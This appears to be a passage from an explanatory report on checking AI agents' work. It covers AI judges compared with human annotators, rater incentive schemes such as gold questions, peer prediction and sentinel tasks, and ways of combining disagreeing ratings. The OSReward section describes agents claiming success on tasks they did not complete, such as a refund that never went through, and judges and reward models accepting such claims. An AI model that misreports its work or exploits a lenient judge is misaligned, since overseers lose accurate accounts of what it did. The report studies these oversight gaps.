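| Human reviewers | 95.4 | 98.4 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 97.6 | Over 5,000 hours, including annotators |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 82.0 | 97.0 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 94.3 | $249.60 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 80.9 | 97.6 | 62.0 | 69.2 | 94.8 | $155.04 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 75.7 | 97.7 | 58.9 | 52.8 | 93.3 | $15.45 |

The AI judges do well on completion because a finished subgoal usually leaves visible evidence, such as a new file in a folder. But feasibility can depend on things that are not on the screen, such as a menu option that seems not to exist until the agent opens the right submenu. Progress can be a matter of opinion, for example when the agent adds a function to a program but also introduces a bug.

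Human reviewers also found these two questions harder, but they scored only 6 points lower on feasibility than on completion, while Sol scored 32 points lower. Sol was too optimistic, marking 5.1% of targeted subgoals as infeasible when the annotators marked 15.3%. It did slightly better on feasibility with reasoning turned off. A judge that always answered "feasible" would score about 46, so 61.9 is a poor result.

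The instructions may explain part of this. Annotators had detailed rules, including that creating a substitute for a missing file does not make the original subgoal feasible. The judge's prompt explained how to identify the targeted subgoal, but for feasibility and progress it contained only a yes-or-no question. These results don't show how much of the gap would remain if the judge had the same rules. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) also found that its judges agreed with people less on how an agent had worked than on the outcome, in all three settings tested.

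In the kettle case, an AI judge would probably detect that the refund had gone through. But it might have trouble determining whether a search failed because the shop had no policy on lids or because the agent had looked in the wrong place.

Sol cost far less than human judges, at about 82 cents per run. Even at $5 an hour, 5,000 hours of human work would cost $25,000, a hundred times Sol's total. A developer who needs to know only which subgoals an agent completed could use Luna for about 5 cents per run.

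At these prices, developers can afford step labels for many more agents. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used Sol to judge more than a dozen agents. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but spent 59 steps on actions irrelevant to its goal, which a pass-or-fail label would not have recorded.

### False successes in *OSReward*

*OSReward* tests AI judges on the simpler question of whether the agent completed its task. Sun and colleagues collected runs on websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android. Three members of a team of six computer science graduate students independently labelled each run after reading every screenshot, thought and action. They failed any run in which the agent gave a correct answer without finding or checking it on the computer.

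All three agreed on 75% of the 1,128 runs. Two senior reviewers examined each of the other 282 together and reached a verdict by discussion rather than by vote. The team discarded 109 runs with quality problems, leaving 440 successes and 579 failures. The labelling took roughly 800 hours, about 47 minutes for each of the 1,019 final runs.

Even this process left some mistakes. Senior reviewers re-examined 373 difficult runs and found 18 with the wrong verdict. An older collection, AgentRewardBench, did worse in a small check for *The Art of Building Verifiers*, in which an expert re-examined 30 apparent successes and judged 8 to be failures. In one, the agent had to find an item pictured in a desktop screenshot but chose a mobile screenshot.

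Sun and colleagues tested 27 AI judges. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, agreeing with the human verdict on 89.7% of runs, close to the 90% they regard as the working minimum for training. But on 284 hard runs, most of which the human annotators had disagreed on, it agreed with the verdict only 69.7% of the time. Since 70% of the hard runs were failures, a judge that marked every run a failure would have done about as well. The average judge scored 52%. The models tested date from about May 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

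Two thirds of the judges' errors were accepting an unfinished task as complete. The judges seem to rely on the agent's own account of its work. Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts. Giving the judges a different selection of screenshots changed only 5–7%, no more than running the same judge again with some randomness. An agent that ends its run with "I have refunded the customer" might therefore get a pass even if the payment failed. A majority vote of three judges was only about one point more accurate than the best single judge, because the best judges tended to make the same mistakes.

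A judge that can inspect the computer can check the agent's claims directly. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a verifier that reads the trajectory and can then use the computer to look for missing evidence. *VeriCUA* (2026) has its judge check each unresolved requirement through the application's interface or by running code, and reports closer agreement with reference labels. The shop's judge could look up the payment record, but it would need access to the system as the agent left it, which a developer can't provide for old recordings.

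### Training on AI judgements

Training on AI feedback means replacing some or all of the human ratings with an AI judge's. The judge can score the agent directly during training, but this is expensive. Sun and colleagues estimate that a modest training run needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8. They therefore used strong judges to label a large collection of agent runs and trained a smaller reward model, OS-Shepherd-9B, on those labels. The smaller model could supply the same number of verdicts for about $68.

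Several AI judges, rather than people, rated each run in this training collection, and the researchers kept the roughly 85% on which nearly all the judges agreed. They then gave the model extra training on false successes that it recognised only some of the time. The share of failed runs the model caught on the hard test rose from 14.1% to 57.6%, but the share of successful runs it accepted on the full test fell from 98.9% to 86.6%.

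These results show that AI labels can make a reward model much better at catching failures. But OS-Shepherd-9B still accepts over 40% of the hard failures, and an agent in training would be rewarded for each one. Filtering by agreement may also limit the method. It removes many of the cases where one judge made an isolated mistake, but keeps those where all the judges made the same mistake. It also leaves the model with little practice on the runs the judges disagreed on, where it may most need human verdicts.

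### Sending uncertain cases to people

*OSWorld-Pro* and *OSReward* divide the work in a similar way. People carefully label a sample of runs, researchers test AI judges against those labels, and a judge then rates the runs that people have no time for. A developer can go further and send the judge's uncertain cases to people.

Whether human review is worthwhile depends on the cost of a mistake and on how much better people are at the cases in question. Suppose a review costs $2 and a wrong verdict on a refund costs the shop $40. The review pays for itself if it reduces the chance of a wrong verdict by more than 5 percentage points. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) trains a model to decide when content moderation cases need human review, using signs of uncertainty in an AI moderator's answers. It needs training examples with known correct decisions, and it assumes fixed costs for reviews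 and errors. A shop would have to vary the cost of an error by item, since wrongly refunding a fridge costs more than wrongly refunding a kettle.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested routing between an AI judge and human raters at Google DeepMind. The AI judged 50 times whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers was accurate, and the researchers treated the share of its answers that agreed as its confidence. If 62% or fewer agreed, they used the human raters' majority verdict instead.

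People were less accurate than the AI overall (80.6% compared with 87.7%), but more accurate on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident (71.3% compared with 60.5%). Combining the two raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, with people deciding only 15% of cases. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the raters could see search results and quotations that the AI had found, though this evidence stopped helping once they had more practice. Raters relied too much on the AI when they were shown its verdict and confidence. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so the gain might be a little smaller on new sentences.

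A larger experiment, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), was less encouraging. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including plans and actions by agents. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. They made different mistakes, so a router that always picked whichever was right would have reached 78.0%. The routers the researchers tested did 0.3 percentage points worse on average than using the better of the two alone.

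The routers had trouble detecting when the AI was wrong. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, Sonnet reported higher confidence in the correct one only 73% of the time. Shi and colleagues also deliberately chose tasks that were difficult for both people and AI. Jain and colleagues used a judge whose confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, and this seems to matter more than the number of cases sent to people.

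AI help made the raters worse at catching the AI's mistakes. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time when working alone, but only 20.6% of the time after seeing three possible answers from the model. Their accuracy at recognising detailed unsafe plans by agents also fell, from 89.7% to 81.2%. A company that wants people to correct an AI judge should be careful about showing them its answers first.

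Developers can also use a cheap AI judge first and send only the cases it is unsure about to an expensive one. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) did this during training and got better results than when it sent the same number of randomly chosen cases. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a fast judge called Jev passed its least certain 10% of cases on one test to Claude Opus. The pair scored 90.7% at 15% of the cost of Opus alone, which scored 91.7%. With a weaker first judge, 80% of cases had to go to Opus to get within a point of its score. People could then decide the cases that remain uncertain after both judges, as *Ask a Strong LLM Judge* suggests for its own system.

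None of these arrangements would catch a false success that the judge accepts with high confidence. If the kettle agent reports a refund that never went through, and the judge confidently marks it as a success, the case won't reach a person. The shop would also need people to review a random sample of the cases with confident verdicts, ideally without seeing those verdicts first, as the *OSWorld-Pro* reviewers did.

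## Paying raters for honest effort

When a shop has people review a sample of its agent's runs, it can't tell from a "pass" whether the rater read the whole trajectory or only the last message. It also can't catch careless raters by checking their verdicts against the right answers, because it hired them to supply those answers. Preference pairs may not even have a right answer, since two careful people can honestly prefer different messages to the same customer.

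Economists call this moral hazard: one side pays for work whose quality depends on effort it can't observe. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a rater who considers some preference pairs properly and flips a coin on the rest. If she considers a share η of the pairs, and a share q of careful people would choose output A, she chooses A with probability

ηq + (1 − η)/2

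Suppose 90% of careful raters prefer A to B. If raters consider only half of the pairs and guess at random on the rest, A will win 70% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this shrinks A's lead in reward score from 2.2 to 0.85. Collecting more ratings from the same people won't help, because the average will still settle at 70%. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets. A company can't easily judge a rater by how the agent turns out, because training mixes the work of many raters and the results arrive late.

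### Gold questions

A gold question is a task with a known answer, mixed into a rater's work to measure her accuracy. The shop might include a run in which the agent plainly broke the returns policy, and withhold a bonus from any rater who approves it.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a good gold question has a near-certain answer and looks like ordinary work. If careful people split evenly on a pair, a "wrong" choice is no evidence of carelessness. If the question stands out, a rater can save her attention for it. They choose the pairs for which an existing reward model predicts the strongest preference. In most of the six datasets they tried, the model's prediction matched the human choice on over 90% of the tenth of pairs with the strongest predicted preferences.

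They then tested 90 annotators on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants. Some saw gold questions chosen this way, and others saw obvious checks such as "Please select the first option". In both groups, the researchers compared people who got every check right with people who missed at least one. The difference in accuracy on ordinary pairs was larger with the gold questions, so they identified careful raters better. It is harder to tell from this comparison whether they also made anyone more careful.

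Gold questions are chosen because their answers are certain, which also makes them easy. A rater who passes them shows that she pays attention, but not that she can judge a close case. The company needs a few dozen to a hundred of them, because raters can learn to recognise a small set. Labelling that many is practical for short replies but not for long agent runs. *OSWorld-Pro* needed 16 hours per run, and at that rate 50 gold runs would take about 800 hours to label.

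If a bonus depends on reaching a pass mark, raters who are comfortably above it can also reduce their effort until they only just pass. More gold questions make the test more precise, but they let raters aim closer to the mark. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate how much a company loses compared with one that could see effort directly. With n checked items, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for a pass-or-fail bonus and 1/n for a bonus that rises steadily with the score. Going from 100 to 400 checked items would cut the loss by about 56% with the pass-or-fail bonus and by 75% with the steady bonus. No payment rule shrinks the loss at a faster rate than the steady bonus.

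### Second reviewers and repeated questions

A company without gold questions can ask a second person to rate the same item and compare the two ratings. This works well if careful people nearly always agree, as they did on the step labels in *OSWorld-Pro*, but badly for matters of taste. If 60% of careful people prefer output A, two careful raters will agree only 52% of the time, while a rater who flips a coin will agree with a careful one 50% of the time. The company would need thousands of pairs of ratings to tell the coin-flipper from a careful rater. If 90% prefer A, careful raters will agree 82% of the time, and a few dozen pairs would be enough.

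The reviewer's effort is as hard to observe as the rater's. A reviewer who sees the original rating can approve it without reading anything, so the company has to either hide that rating until she has given her own or check her work too.

Liu, Wang and colleagues propose checking raters against themselves instead. A company can repeat a question later and see whether the rater gives the same answer, so differences in taste between people don't affect the result. They show that this can require checking fewer items than expert review. The method catches raters who answer at random, but it misses those who always choose the longer reply, because their answers are perfectly consistent.

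### Paying for agreement

Companies can also pay raters when their verdicts match, which requires neither an answer key nor an expert. Suppose that 80% of an agent's runs are good, and that a careful rater judges any run correctly 85% of the time, independently of the other rater. The table shows how often two raters would give the same verdict.

| What the two raters do | Match on the same run | Match on two different runs | Difference |
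|---|---|---|---|
| Both check carefully | 74.5% | 58.8% | 15.7 points |
| One checks, the other always answers "pass" | 71% | 71% | 0 |
| Both always answer "pass" | 100% | 100% | 0 |

If the company pays each rater $1 when their answers on the same run match, two careful raters earn 74.5 cents each per run on average, while two lazy raters who always answer "pass" earn the full dollar. A lazy rater paired with a careful one still averages 71 cents, so checking would earn her only 3.5 cents more, which is very little for reading a whole trajectory.

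Agreement pay can also penalize a rater for reporting a fault she worked to find. Suppose 90% of the runs are good and a careful rater finds a fault in a run. An equally careful colleague has only a 42% chance of reporting a fault in the same run, so the first rater will earn more on average by answering "pass", and the shop would lose the fault reports it most needs.

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules designed to avoid this by basing each rater's pay on how their reports relate to another rater's. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) traces it to 2005 work by Miller and colleagues, whose method required the buyer to know in advance how raters' answers would be related. In 2013 Dasgupta and Ghosh removed this requirement for yes-or-no questions by having each rater answer many similar ones.

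A later version called correlated agreement pays according to the last column of the table. A rater gains a point when her verdict on a run matches her colleague's verdict on the same run, and loses a point when it matches her colleague's verdict on a different run. Someone who always answers "pass" will match equally often in both cases and score zero on average. Two careful raters score 0.157 per run because they tend to notice the same faults.

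This depends on the tasks being similar, the raters not coordinating their answers, and the colleague making an effort. A careful rater whose colleague always answers "pass" scores zero too, so if everyone is lazy, nobody gains by checking first. The company would still need some gold questions to get raters to start checking.

The guarantee also concerns the average score, whereas companies often pay a bonus only above a cutoff. A variant called the peer truth serum pays more for a match on a rare answer. With the table's numbers, matching on "fail" would pay $3.45 and matching on "pass" $1.41. An honest rater averages $1.38 per run, and someone who always answers "fail" averages $1. But always answering "fail" earns the top payment on 29% of runs, compared with only 16% for honest answers, so a rater who needs a very high score may prefer it. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues show that a company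 can fix this by using the score to set the rater's chance of winning a fixed prize, but pay then depends more on luck and less on the rater's work.

Peer prediction for preference pairs is at an earlier stage. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan propose a peer-agreement rule for such pairs, but they only "hope to prove" that it rewards effort and honesty.

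### Why a better AI is more expensive to check

Raters often check an AI's answers, as the annotators for *Counsel* did, instead of starting from scratch. The more accurate the AI is, the less a rater gains by checking it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that it affects every payment rule based only on accuracy.

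Suppose that checking an item costs a rater 1 unit of effort and catches 80% of the AI's errors, and that the AI is wrong on a share p of items. If she accepts everything, her answers are right with probability 1 − p. If she checks, this rises to 1 − 0.2p, a gain of 0.8p. A bonus b for each correct item makes checking worthwhile only if

b ≥ 1/(0.8p)

The bonus must be at least 6.25 units when the AI is wrong 20% of the time, and at least 125 when it is wrong 1% of the time. At the 1% error rate, the company would pay the bonus on 99.8% of items, nearly always because the AI was already right. Each error the rater corrected would cost the company about 15,600 units, compared with 37.5 at the 20% error rate.

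Yin and colleagues show that if pay is linear in the number of correct answers, it must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. Under any other rule based on accuracy, pay must grow at least in proportion to log(1/p), assuming the rater values each extra dollar equally. As the error rate falls from 20% to 1%, 1/p rises twentyfold and log(1/p) rises less than threefold. A nonlinear rule might therefore slow the increase considerably, but it couldn't stop it. The result applies to agreement pay, and to gold questions if the AI makes errors on them at its usual rate.

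A company can avoid this by planting errors. If the AI's own error rate is p and the company replaces the AI's answer with a known wrong one in 10% of items, the rater sees an error rate of 0.1 + 0.9p. That rate can't fall below 10%, however good the AI becomes.

| AI's own error rate | Minimum bonus per correct item | Minimum bonus with errors planted in 10% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.25 | 4.5 |
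| 5% | 25 | 8.6 |
| 1% | 125 | 11.5 |
| 0.1% | 1,250 | 12.4 |

Yin and colleagues' remedy is to pay the bonus only when a rater corrects an error planted in what they call a sentinel task. In the example, the bonus would have to be 1/(0.8 × 0.1), or 12.5 units, whatever the AI's own error rate. This is slightly more than 11.5, but the rater would earn it on only 8% of items. The company would pay an average of 1 unit per item in bonuses, compared with about 11.2 if it paid 11.5 for every correct item. It would also pay a basic wage and the cost of preparing the sentinel tasks.

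A sentinel works only if raters can't recognise it without doing the check. If they can identify every sentinel, they have no reason to check anything else. The company can make a sentinel by altering the AI's answer, for example by deleting the mark on a known fault in a customer-support run, but a clumsy alteration may stand out. It can also reuse real mistakes that people corrected earlier. These look natural, but an accurate AI produces few of them. The disguise can be imperfect. If raters think an ordinary item is 8% likely to be a sentinel when the true rate is 10%, a bonus of 15.6 units will still make checking worthwhile.

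In simulations with survey and protein data, Yin and colleagues' full method cost 70–80% less than the alternatives for equally precise estimates. The method also chose which items to send to raters, so not all of the saving came from sentinels. The simulated raters responded to bonuses, though sometimes more weakly than the company expected, and real people may be less predictable.

Some raters rely on an AI for reasons other than saving effort. In an experiment with 410 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that people who saw an AI's suggestions adopted many of them and felt more confident, but worked no faster. If an AI's answer has changed a rater's mind, a bonus for effort may not change it back. Sentinels also need a known error, so they can test a rater's judgment of whether a refund broke the shop's policy, but not of which of two apologies is kinder.

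### Raters who use AI to do the rating

A rater can also use an AI that the company didn't provide, as the contractors fired from OpenAI's projects did. One contractor told Cox that colleagues used AI "all the time" and that doing so was the surest way to get removed. A dismissed contractor said they had "needed a little boost". Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

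Catching raters who use chatbots depends largely on human judgment. An internal document tells reviewers not to use AI detectors because they "are not reliable". Reviewers look instead for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and work finished very quickly. They must judge the overall pattern and not tell a contractor what gave them away. These clues are mostly useful for written criticism, because a rater who asks a chatbot which of two replies is better and then clicks on it leaves no prose to examine.

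Measured rates of suspected AI use vary widely by platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk in summer 2025, with about 50 people on each. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, either for copying questions and pasting in long answers or for admitting they used AI. A larger study of 928 Prolific participants from the same period, *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, used keystroke records and found that about 9% had submitted answers consistent with AI help or another form of outsourcing.

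The best evidence on workers' everyday use of AI comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all weekly users, with records of 712,930 submissions. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT to help with a study at least once, they had done so in only 1% of submissions. The rate did not rise detectably over more than three years. It may be an underestimate, since most of these workers also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see. But weekly ChatGPT users probably rely on it more than the average worker does.

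A few workers accounted for most of the AI use. The top 5% produced 64% of the assisted submissions, and without them the overall rate would have been 0.4%. A platform could therefore prevent much of this AI use by tracking suspicious work across projects instead of judging each answer separately. Workers currently run little risk of losing payment, since buyers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 that the researchers could confirm had both violated instructions banning AI and received a payment decision.

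These were research studies, and people who rate AI agents may behave differently. But about half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's AI detector doesn't screen. AI use was also more common in longer and better-paid studies, and reviewing an agent's run tends to take longer and pay more.

Instructions can help with people who mostly want to do good work. Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* cites research in which explaining why AI was not allowed reduced its use from 10.9% to 7.1%. Blocking copy and paste is less promising. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, AI use fell to an estimated 27.5% or more, but 29.4% of people gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

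Raters who copy an AI's answers are a particular problem for peer prediction. If two raters copy the same chatbot, they will match on the same run much more often than on different runs, and correlated agreement will reward them as if they had both checked. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) suggest that the buyer also put the questions to an AI, group the runs by its answers, and compare raters only within each group. Among runs that the AI passed, two copying raters will answer "pass" every time, so they will score zero because they match as often on different runs as on the same run. Careful raters can still score well by noticing the same faults that the AI missed.

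The method worked best against simulated cheats who either copied the AI or answered at random. It assumes the buyer's AI gives answers similar to those of the AI the raters used. A rater who forms her own opinion and then selectively mixes it with the AI's could still escape detection.

### Deliberate bad ratings

One contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they chose answers at random or purposely picked the worst one to sabotage training. Picking the worst answer does more damage than guessing. Suppose that 90% of careful people prefer output A. If one rater in ten guesses, A's share falls to 86%. If one in ten reverses every choice, it falls to 82%. The contractor doubted that their sabotage made much difference among hundreds of raters, which is probably right for one person acting alone.

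Consistent sabotage is also fairly easy to catch. A rater who reverses every verdict will fail nearly all the gold questions and get a negative score under correlated agreement. A rater who reverses only close calls is much harder to distinguish from someone with unusual taste. Extra pay for effort doesn't address the motive for sabotage, because a saboteur already has to make the effort of reading the answers to know which is worst.

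### Staking money on a rating

Some companies have tried to discourage bad ratings by asking raters to stake their own money. In theory, this could solve the problem of paying people to check an accurate AI, because Yin and colleagues' result assumes that pay never falls below zero. Suppose again that the AI is wrong 1% of the time and that a rater forfeits 125 units for each wrong verdict. On average, she loses 1.25 units per item if she accepts everything and 0.25 if she checks. The difference makes up for the 1 unit of effort that checking takes, and the company needs to pay her only about 1.25 units per item to cover that effort and her remaining losses. But she must be able to afford the occasional loss of 125 units, and somebody must know which verdicts were wrong.

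Sapien's *Proof-of-Quality* replaces that knowledge with consensus. It runs on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain jointly. A buyer defines what good work looks like, contributors submit work, and validators deposit tokens as a stake and judge the work. Validators commit to their verdicts before anyone reveals them, so they can't simply copy one another. The final decision weights each verdict by the validator's stake. Validators on the winning side earn rewards, and the others lose part of their stake, which is called slashing. Sapien promotes the result as a "trusted signal" that an agent's builder could require before a high-stakes action, but its description includes no accuracy measurements.

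Reppo's *Stake-Assured Human Feedback* describes a milder version. Voters lock up tokens to get voting power, which they use to support or oppose submissions. Locking up more tokens, or locking them up for longer, gives a voter more power. Voters can't withdraw the tokens until the lockup period ends, but the paper mentions no slashing for being in the minority. The owner of each market decides who has enough expertise to take part. The paper claims that staking can find useful ratings faster than flat-rate pay alone, but offers no measurements to support this. It explicitly does not claim that "capital concentration automatically reveals truth".

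Consensus is reliable when raters judge independently and are usually right. If five raters are each right 85% of the time, their majority is right 97% of the time. But if the agent's mistake is easy to miss and each rater has only a 40% chance of noticing it, the majority will be right only 32% of the time. A system like Sapien's will then usually punish the raters who noticed it. Weighting votes by stake adds another risk, since a validator with more than half of the stake decides every case alone.

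Validators still have an incentive to guess what others will say even when verdicts are hidden until everyone has committed. They can all answer "pass" or ask the same chatbot. Slashing discourages honest disagreement even more than ordinary agreement pay does, because a rater who reports a rare fault can lose money as well as miss a bonus.

### ERC-8004 and its validation registry

ERC-8004 is a standard for recording information about AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. It is meant to help people and agents decide whether to trust an agent they have never dealt with. An identity registry lists agents, a reputation registry collects feedback from their clients, and a validation registry is supposed to record independent checks of their work.

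To request a check, an agent's owner names a validator and points to the data it needs. The validator, which might be a trusted judge or a group that reruns the job with money at stake, responds with a score from 0 to 100. Ethereum's published text leaves rewards and slashing to whoever runs the validation, so a registry entry doesn't guarantee that anyone would have lost money for a false score. Since the owner chooses the validator, a client would also need to know whether that validator is reliable.

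The standard launched on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied its use on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base until 13 May and found no confirmed deployment of the validation registry on any of them, so there were no results to test whether staked validation works.

They did find plenty of evidence about the reputation registry, which requires no stake. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as Sybils, accounts that appear to act together under false separate identities. Without the flagged feedback, 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base would have no valid feedback left. The median cost of faking or destroying a reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains.

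## Combining ratings from people who disagree

Even real raters who make an honest effort will sometimes disagree about the same refund, and the shop still has to decide whether to let it stand. The simplest rule is majority vote. If five raters are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, there is a 30.9% chance that exactly three are right, a 36.0% chance that four are and a 16.8% chance that all five are, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. Eleven such raters would reach 92%. But if all five make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and paying for the four extra raters adds no accuracy.

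Majority vote also gives every rater the same weight, so two careless raters can outvote a careful one. A company with enough gold questions can measure each rater's accuracy and weight the votes accordingly. Otherwise, it can try to estimate accuracy from the ratings themselves.

### Estimating each rater's error rates

The standard way to combine ratings from people who disagree is the Dawid-Skene method, which Dawid and Skene proposed in 1979 to estimate patients' true answers from recorded ones. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls it a workhorse of crowdsourcing. The method uses the current best guess about the right answers to estimate each rater's error rates, uses those error rates to improve the guess, and then repeats both steps.

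Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal review ten refunds that the agent issued and approve the ones they think followed the shop's policy. The table groups the refunds by how the three voted.

| Number of refunds | Ana | Ben | Cal | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Reject | Reject | Approve | Reject |
| 3 | Reject | Approve | Reject | Reject |
| 3 | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 1 | Reject | Approve | Approve | Approve |

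The shop starts by assuming that the majority is always right, which makes six refunds bad and four good. On that assumption, Ana rejected all six bad refunds and one of the four good ones. Ben and Cal each approved all the good refunds and half of the bad ones.

The shop then looks at each refund again, using this formula and its counterpart for good refunds:

P(bad, given the votes) ∝ share of refunds that are bad × P(each rater's vote, if the refund is bad), multiplied over all raters

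For the last refund in the table, the two results are:

Bad: 0.6 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15

Good: 0.4 × 0.25 × 1 × 1 = 0.10

The refund is therefore bad with probability 0.15/(0.15 + 0.10), or 60%, although two of the three raters approved it. Ben and Cal approve so many bad refunds that their approvals are weak evidence. The other nine verdicts stay the same. In the next round, the shop counts this refund as 60% bad when it recalculates the error rates, which raises the probability that it is bad to 83%. The shop repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing much.

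Once the company has its estimates, the method amounts to a weighted vote, as *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) explains. A rater with the same accuracy p on good and bad refunds has a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). That is 2.2 for a rater who is right 90% of the time and 0.85 for one who is right 70% of the time, so the first rater can outvote two like the second, but not three. A rater who guesses has a weight of zero. A saboteur who reverses most verdicts has a negative weight, so her vote counts toward the opposite verdict.

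An extension called GLAD also accounts for how difficult each case is. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), it sets the chance of a correct label at 1/(1 + exp(−ability × ease)). A rater with an ability of 2 would be right 88% of the time on a refund with an ease of 1, but only 55% of the time on one with an ease of 0.1. Mislabeling a hard case therefore lowers her estimated ability less than mislabeling an easy one.

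These methods can do worse than a simple majority vote when their assumptions are wrong. Dawid-Skene assumes that raters err independently once the true answer is fixed. If Ben and Cal both copy the same chatbot, the method will treat their agreement as independent confirmation, and it may rate Ana as less accurate for disagreeing with them. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) notes that majority vote is more robust than Dawid-Skene to a wrong model. Ten refunds are also far too few to establish that Ana never misses a bad one.

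### Mistakes and differences of opinion

Dawid-Skene also assumes that every refund has one right answer, which is reasonable if the policy is clear. But if the raters are judging whether the agent's message was rude, Ana may have higher standards than Ben and Cal, and there may be no error to correct.

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had people rate the safety of conversations in which someone tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad answer. In one part of the collection, 123 Americans from a range of ages and ethnic groups each rated the same 350 conversations, whereas most projects use three to five raters per conversation. A safety expert also labelled each conversation, and the majority of raters disagreed with the expert on 34% of them, usually by rating as safe a conversation that the expert considered unsafe. The experts know the safety guidelines better because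 they write them, but they can't decide by expertise alone what ordinary users should have to put up with.

Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, including people who finished suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. But someone who marks everything "safe" may be lazy or just hard to offend, and they acknowledge that telling sincere disagreement from error needs more work. This is even harder with few raters. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) points out that a 2–1 split on a hate-speech label may only mean that one person misread the post.

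Some disagreement is between demographic groups. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, collected ratings of answers to gender-related prompts from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. But people within each group also disagreed a lot. Their agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa. Recruiting equal numbers of men and women therefore doesn't ensure that the raters represent the range of opinion within each group.

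People often answer questions on which they have no real opinion, which creates disagreement that reflects neither error nor values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The repeated questions that expose random guessing can also reveal when a rater has no settled opinion.

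Whether a minority opinion should get extra weight depends on why the shop asked for ratings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who apply the designers' own standards, raters who provide evidence about some fact, and raters who have the authority to decide for a wider public. Raters who judge whether a refund follows policy are applying the shop's standards, and the shop can overrule anyone who misapplies them. If it asks customers what tone they want, it has less reason to treat an unusual answer as a mistake, and it may want to give more weight to groups that are scarce among its raters.

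### What a single reward model loses

A reward model trained on everyone's preference pairs gives each output one score, no matter who reads it. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms those who need the money.

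Suppose that 80 of every 100 users gain 1 unit of benefit each when the chatbot leaves out the grant, while the other 20 lose 10 units each. Leaving it out does more harm than good, because the losses total 200 units and the gains total 80. But a preference pair records only which answer someone chose, so a reward model trained on this 80–20 split scores the answer without the grant 1.4 points higher.

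Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough data on randomly chosen pairs, this kind of training ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others. The result can depend on which other options are in the data. For example, the message about the kettle might have three versions, with no apology, a short apology or a long one. Sixty percent of raters might prefer no apology, then the short one, then the long one, while the other 40% prefer the short apology, then the long one, then none.

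| Message | Preferred to the first alternative | Preferred to the second alternative | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No apology | 60% (over short) | 60% (over long) | 60% |
| Short apology | 40% (over none) | 100% (over long) | 70% |
| Long apology | 40% (over none) | 0% (over short) | 20% |

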